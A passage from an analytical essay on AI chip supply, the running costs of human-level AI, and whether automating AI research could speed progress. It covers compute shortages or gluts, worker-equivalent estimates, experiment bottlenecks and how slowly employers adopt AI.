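| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

On this measure, chip capacity far exceeded demand. But Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only 3.4-fold. At those rates, a 36-fold surplus would last 3.3 years and a 13-fold surplus 2.4 years.

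The true surplus was probably much smaller, because many customers want larger models and many chips do other work. Epoch AI's guesses about profit margins imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about 3.75 times as much per token to serve as Kimi K2.6. At that higher cost, and with only 44 per cent of the chips running inference (the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025), the 13-fold surplus would shrink to 1.5-fold and last less than five months. Epoch AI left out older chips and those of other manufacturers, which would extend the surplus somewhat.

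Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converted to about a million written tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at one of these rates, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

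At the longest request length, the upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply. It seems unrealistic, though, because 14 million people would normally have to use as much as a spending limit for some of Apple's engineers allows. The lower figure is more plausible and equals 40 per cent of the capacity.

By May, there were also direct signs of a shortage. Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 per cent that year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Anthropic had agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre and part of another. OpenAI had added Amazon to its cloud suppliers in February.

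H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022, still seemed scarce in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, above the transaction price in its title. Epoch AI's sales data put the purchase price of an H100 at about $25,000. Even at $2.74 an hour, continuous rental would bring in that much in about 380 days, before the costs of power, networking and buildings.

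AI shares then fell. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, links to a report that the Nasdaq 100 companies lost about $1.8 trillion in value after votes on data centres in early November. GPU rental prices did not collapse. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, and says that H100 and H200 prices also rose that week.

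One week of mixed price changes is weak evidence of a trend, and the two October figures show how much measures of rental prices can differ. But the rental prices suggest that customers were still using the chips heavily. Share prices depend more on the earnings investors expect in later years, so they can fall while every chip is in use.

Scarcity can push the market price of AI work well above its operating cost. The hypothetical server used earlier assumed $3 per chip-hour, so anyone renting similar chips at $9.52 would pay about three times as much per token. This higher price would delay affordability by about five months if the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, or by about a year if it falls threefold a year.

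### Who gets the chips

The leading developers can add AI workers faster than the world adds chips, because they start with a small share of the chips. Epoch AI's May article estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Between 12 and 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide, so the three companies had 20 to 30 per cent of the total. The AI labs within Google and Meta may have had another 15 per cent.

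Other companies used the rest for many purposes, including smaller language models, image generation and biology. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and its other services.

Developers also divide their own chips among research, training and customers. The three companies have 25 per cent of the world's chips and use 44 per cent of those for inference, so about 11 per cent of the world's chips run their models, the middle of the range estimated earlier. If over two and a half years their share of the world's chips rose to 50 per cent and they used 70 per cent of those for inference, 35 per cent of the world's chips would run their models, 3.2 times the earlier share. This would multiply the annual growth of their capacity by 1.6, so if agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, theirs would grow about 7.4-fold.

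Chips can shift quickly to running human-level AI if it is worth more than the work they were doing before. Anthropic's deal with xAI moved the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s from one developer to another without anyone making a new chip. But using more chips to serve customers leaves fewer for research, which could slow the development of better models.

The gain ends when there are no more chips to take over. In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. If the world's total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did most recently, they would need all of it after about 3.7 years, in the second half of 2029.

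Their spending shows no sign yet of slowing enough to avoid this. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year and puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Chips are also becoming more cost-effective, so the computing power these companies buy can grow faster than their spending unless rental prices rise.

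After that point, the developers could keep quadrupling their computing power only if the whole industry did the same. With chips becoming 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, investment would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8 per cent of today's gross world product. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise capacity would keep growing, but more slowly.

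### The case for a glut

Supply could also exceed demand. Li and Bye's revenue check suggested that, at current prices, the leading developers may need only 4 to 8 per cent of the compute available at the end of 2027 to serve their paying customers. Better models and software reduce the hardware needed for each task. If customers don't find enough new work for AI, these savings will leave chips idle.

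A shortage can lead to a glut, because companies order chips and buildings long before they know how much customers will want. Suppose they plan for demand to grow 4.7-fold a year, the current growth rate of Anthropic's revenue, but it grows only threefold. After two years, capacity has grown 22-fold and demand ninefold. If the two were equal at the start, almost 60 per cent of the capacity is now idle.

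Some investors already see similarities with the dot-com bubble. Ghosts in the Machine cites one such comparison, prompted by the chip company Marvell's $115 billion deal to buy Lumentum. Both companies' shares fell after the deal.

The main argument against a glut is that cheaper AI has so far created more demand than it has removed. The number of tokens processed grew about tenfold a year while the cost of a given ability fell quickly. Epoch AI expects this to continue, with smaller models taking over routine uses and the largest ones being used for work such as programming. In November, it still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

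A glut therefore seems unlikely in the next few months but quite possible in 2027 or 2028, especially if agents still can't do whole jobs. A developer that built human-level AI during a glut could rent idle chips cheaply and run many copies at once. But if the glut had already lasted for years, manufacturers would have cut back their expansion, and the developer would have to wait longer for additional chips.

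## Judging how fast impact follows arrival

If buyers spent $500 billion a year running a human-level AI, they could get the work of 50,000 people at $5,000 an hour, or of 50 million at $5 an hour. Adding 50,000 workers would barely affect the world economy, but that is many times the research staff of any AI company. The speed of impact therefore depends on what the first copies do as well as how many there are.

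### Price and capacity in one estimate

With 2,000 hours in a worker-year,

worker-equivalents = yearly spending / (price per hour × 2,000)

The price has to be for an hour of accepted work, including failed attempts. The $500 billion is about half of what companies are investing in AI in 2026. The table keeps this spending fixed and lets the price fall 5- or 13-fold a year:

| Price at arrival | At arrival | 1 year, 5-fold | 1 year, 13-fold | 2 years, 5-fold | 2 years, 13-fold |
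|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 an hour | 50,000 | 250,000 | 650,000 | 1.25 million | 8.45 million |
| $100 an hour | 2.5 million | 12.5 million | 32.5 million | 62.5 million | 423 million |
| $5 an hour | 50 million | 250 million | 650 million | 1.25 billion | 8.45 billion |

The price at arrival affects the number of workers most, changing it by a factor of 1,000, while the choice between the two rates changes it by a factor of 2.6 after one year and 6.8 after two. Even if forecasters knew the price at arrival to within a factor of ten, the remaining uncertainty would matter more than the choice of rate for over two years. The affordability date is much less sensitive to the price at arrival. Doubling the spending only doubles the number of workers.

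The largest figure, 8.45 billion, is about one worker for every person alive, so employers would probably run out of suitable work first.

Forecasters can easily count better chips twice in this calculation. Suppose the price falls fivefold in a year and spending rises by 70 per cent, as the largest cloud companies' capital spending has. The number of workers then grows 8.5-fold. Multiplying the fivefold fall by the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity for running agents instead gives 23-fold, which is 2.7 times too high after one year and 7.3 times too high after two. Part of that capacity growth comes from chips that do more work per dollar, and the fall in price already includes their effect. A forecaster who starts from the number of chips should add only the savings from software, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about threefold a year for open models.

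### A gradual start, or research first

Ord's argument that an expensive human-level AI would affect society gradually fits the $5,000 case. In ordinary office jobs, 50,000 worker-equivalents would cost $500 billion a year to do work that people do for $5 billion. Hardly any employer would pay that, so most of the budget would go unspent until the price fell close to the $50 wage, 1.8 to 2.9 years after arrival.

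At $5 an hour, the start would be much less gradual. The same budget would buy work worth $5 trillion at that wage, and the AI's owner could spend some of the gain on more chips. Epoch AI notes that extra chips can both run more copies and train a better model. If a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in inference compute, doubling the chips used for each purpose quadruples the output. This holds only within the range where training and inference compute can substitute for each other, and output can grow this way only as fast as manufacturers can supply the chips.

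However, a developer with an expensive system could put its few copies to work on AI research instead of selling the system, and use the results to build better and cheaper models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons to expect companies to automate this work early: it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies already have detailed data on how their own staff do it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that AI progress could then speed up before most of the world knows about it.

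Ord similarly notes that if a developer uses its extra inference compute to train successive models internally, outsiders may know less about the best systems, and the eventual release could be a more abrupt shock. High running costs therefore don't guarantee a gradual start.

Relatively few copies of a human-level AI could match the hours worked by a leading company's researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading companies employ thousands of them. For a company with 2,000, each working 2,000 hours a year, about 460 copies running day and night at human speed would match the total. The cluster in the earlier example could run 580 copies at $2,400 an hour. If the copies were as good as the company's researchers, they would more than double its research labour, but in the wider economy they would replace only about 2,500 workers.

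Those 4 million hours of research would cost $20 billion a year at $5,000 an hour, $9.6 billion at $2,400 and $400 million at $100. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $40 billion a year. If a company with that budget used 44 per cent of its compute for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would have about $22 billion left for research and training. Running the copies would use nearly all of this at $5,000 an hour, but only 2 per cent at $100.

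Chan and colleagues estimate a far larger workforce. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, which gives 20 million AI researchers (range: 2 million to 200 million). But they assume that an expert-level system needs about as much inference as today's models and that it gets all of OpenAI's inference compute. If the system needed 1,000 times as much inference and OpenAI gave it a tenth of that compute, the count would fall to 2,000, which is still about as many as the human researchers in the example.

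### Whether experiments would hold research back

Doubling the research staff might not double the pace of research, because researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not researchers. It cites a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. Automated researchers would need the same chips as experiments, so the essay concludes that a company shouldn't run any until they have better ideas than its best people.

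That conclusion seems too strong. Agents can also write code and monitor experiments, and OpenAI's researchers already use them heavily. But the competition for chips is real, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic model in which even unlimited research labour could speed up progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, the model is

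pace = (0.5 × K^−0.2 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5

where K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, each measured relative to today. For the company with 2,000 researchers, it gives:

| Research labour | Pace, same compute for experiments | Pace, half the compute for experiments | Yearly cost of the added labour at $5,000 an hour | The same at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 0.95 | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
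| 10 times | 2.8 | 1.8 | $180 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 100 times | 6.0 | 3.6 | $2 trillion | $40 billion |
| Unlimited | 32 | 16 | – | – |

If the company has to give up half its experiments to double its research labour, research slows slightly. At $5,000 an hour, using the copies for research would therefore probably be a mistake, unless they were much better than the human staff.

AI could speed up research well before its price falls to an office wage. If the company is willing to move a tenth of its $22 billion from experiments to AI researchers, it can double its research labour once they cost $550 an hour, and research then goes about 30 per cent faster. Starting from $5,000, the price would reach $550 after 0.9 to 1.4 years and the $50 office wage after 1.8 to 2.9 years. On these assumptions, AI research would benefit about a year to a year and a half before ordinary employers did,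 although the first gain would be modest.

Nobody has reliably measured how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how strongly the companies moved from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The result is an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute, while below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up. (The formula above has an elasticity of 0.83.)

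The first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

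Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to guess some of the inputs. Most importantly, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of large experiments hardly varied in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The study is useful for identifying the question of whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but it can't answer it.

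The question was still open in 2026. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers can predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, better algorithms would help less and less while training compute stayed fixed.

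The thought experiment *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares companies with the same compute and different amounts of labour. The question is why adding labour to today's companies should help far less than removing it would hurt. In the formula above, the two effects are fairly similar for a tenfold change, since a tenth of the labour makes research 3.6 times slower and ten times as much makes it 2.8 times faster. They differ much more for a hundredfold change, which makes research 17 times slower or only six times faster. The comparison is therefore a good reason to expect some speed-up from the first AI researchers, but a weaker reason to expect a huge speed-up from millions of them.

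### Dividing research among many workers

Even with plenty of chips, a company has to find useful things for all its AI researchers to do. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that economic models have neglected this problem. A second factory can double the output of robots, but a second research team adds little if it discovers the same thing as the first. The usual models allow for some duplication but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

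Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, describes two obstacles. First, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so an improvement that needs ten two-week rounds of experiments takes 20 weeks however many researchers there are. Second, researchers have to choose different projects, learn from each other's results and combine their work. AI copies could do some of this better than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

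In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the methods for dividing and coordinating it. If those methods improve at least as fast as the labour grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the labour grows but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates explosively, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

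Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Nobody has done this yet, so the size of the effect is a guess. Duplicated work should matter little for 460 copies, which add no more labour than the company already manages, and much more for the 20 million that Chan and colleagues consider possible.

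### Whether the acceleration would last

AI could speed up research once, or research could keep accelerating as better models do more of it. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI took over all AI research, leaving aside any shortage of compute or data. Progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people only if the return to research effort were above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. With returns in that range, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. However, the uncertainty ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1.

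At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, so a company would have to make many of the improvements without training a new model. It could improve an existing model through post-training, but nobody knows by how much.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Better capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and better efficiency lets the same chips do more of those tasks. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

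Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. That figure is not informative as a forecast, especially since the model leaves out compute for experiments, but the simulations do show that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Progress kept accelerating in none of the slowest fifth of simulations by efficiency gains, and in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

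This rate is how fast software alone lowers running costs, so it affects both when human-level AI becomes affordable and how much research could accelerate. It is easy to overestimate. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold "over months or years". They support this with Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of falling prices, while noting that better hardware accounts for part of the fall. A company with a fixed stock of chips gains no workers from the hardware part. At the threefold software gain a year that Gundlach and colleagues found, 100-fold growth would take more than four years. Automated research could raise that rate, but a forecast that starts with the higher rate assumes part of its conclusion.

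### Adoption by everyone else

Once AI costs less than a human wage, employers outside AI companies can afford to use it widely, but they still have to reorganise their work. Inference Magazine points out that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until about 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

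A human-level AI should spread faster than that, because it could use the same software and documents as the remote worker it replaces. But an employer would still have to give it access to confidential systems, decide who is liable for its mistakes and keep somebody available to check its work. In regulated professions, the law may also require a person to take responsibility. Inference Magazine therefore expects many people to end up managing teams of agents. It expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near term, probably towards the lower end, which would be fast by historical standards but far from explosive.

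Evidence from existing AI is mixed. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported on a survey of 1,106 employed adults in the United States, conducted with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

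The two surveys are compatible, since workers can delegate many small tasks without changing a firm's results. They suggest that individual use can spread well before firms see a measurable benefit. But neither survey measures how employers would respond to a system that could do a whole job, and the executives were mostly looking back on much weaker models.

How much this delay matters depends on the price at arrival. Suppose employers first trust human-level AI with the work of a million people and triple that number every year. At $5 an hour, they could afford 50 million worker-equivalents from the start but would take 3.6 years to trust AI with that much work. At $5,000 an hour, the price would be the main obstacle for the first two or three years, and employers could use that time to prepare.

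Governments and local communities could also limit the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects leave fewer chips for everyone, but a developer can reserve the chips it already has for its own research. Such opposition could therefore delay wide use more than internal use.

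### What people would see first

If high running costs make the start gradual, the first sign should be a developer publicly demonstrating a system that can do whole jobs, but at a price few employers would pay. Office employment would then change little for a year or more.

If developers use the copies for research first, the earliest sign would be a rise in the compute they use to run their own agents. Something similar is already happening with systems below human level. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, according to which the share of research and development work its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

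The next sign would be faster progress than the growth in training compute could explain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of general capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI in 2026, after the index had risen 16 points in a little over a year. Even if the engineers were right and AI hadn't helped at all before that rise, the gain is only 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

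They expect any early acceleration to be mainly in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, with slower gains elsewhere. Outsiders could therefore see striking technical results while AI still performed poorly at ordinary jobs.

If compute for experiments were scarce, companies would run many more agents without making much faster progress, and their researchers would spend more time waiting for chips. If the work were hard to divide, additional agents would stop helping even when chips were available, and their results would increasingly overlap. If adoption were the main limit, AI would cost less than a human worker's wage for a year or more while employment hardly changed, and some chips might sit idle.

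Outsiders could easily miss the signs inside companies. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies should report, and Ord notes that the EU's requirements apply only once a model is on the market there. If a developer kept its best system for its own research, the public might first see a later model that was already cheap enough to use widely.
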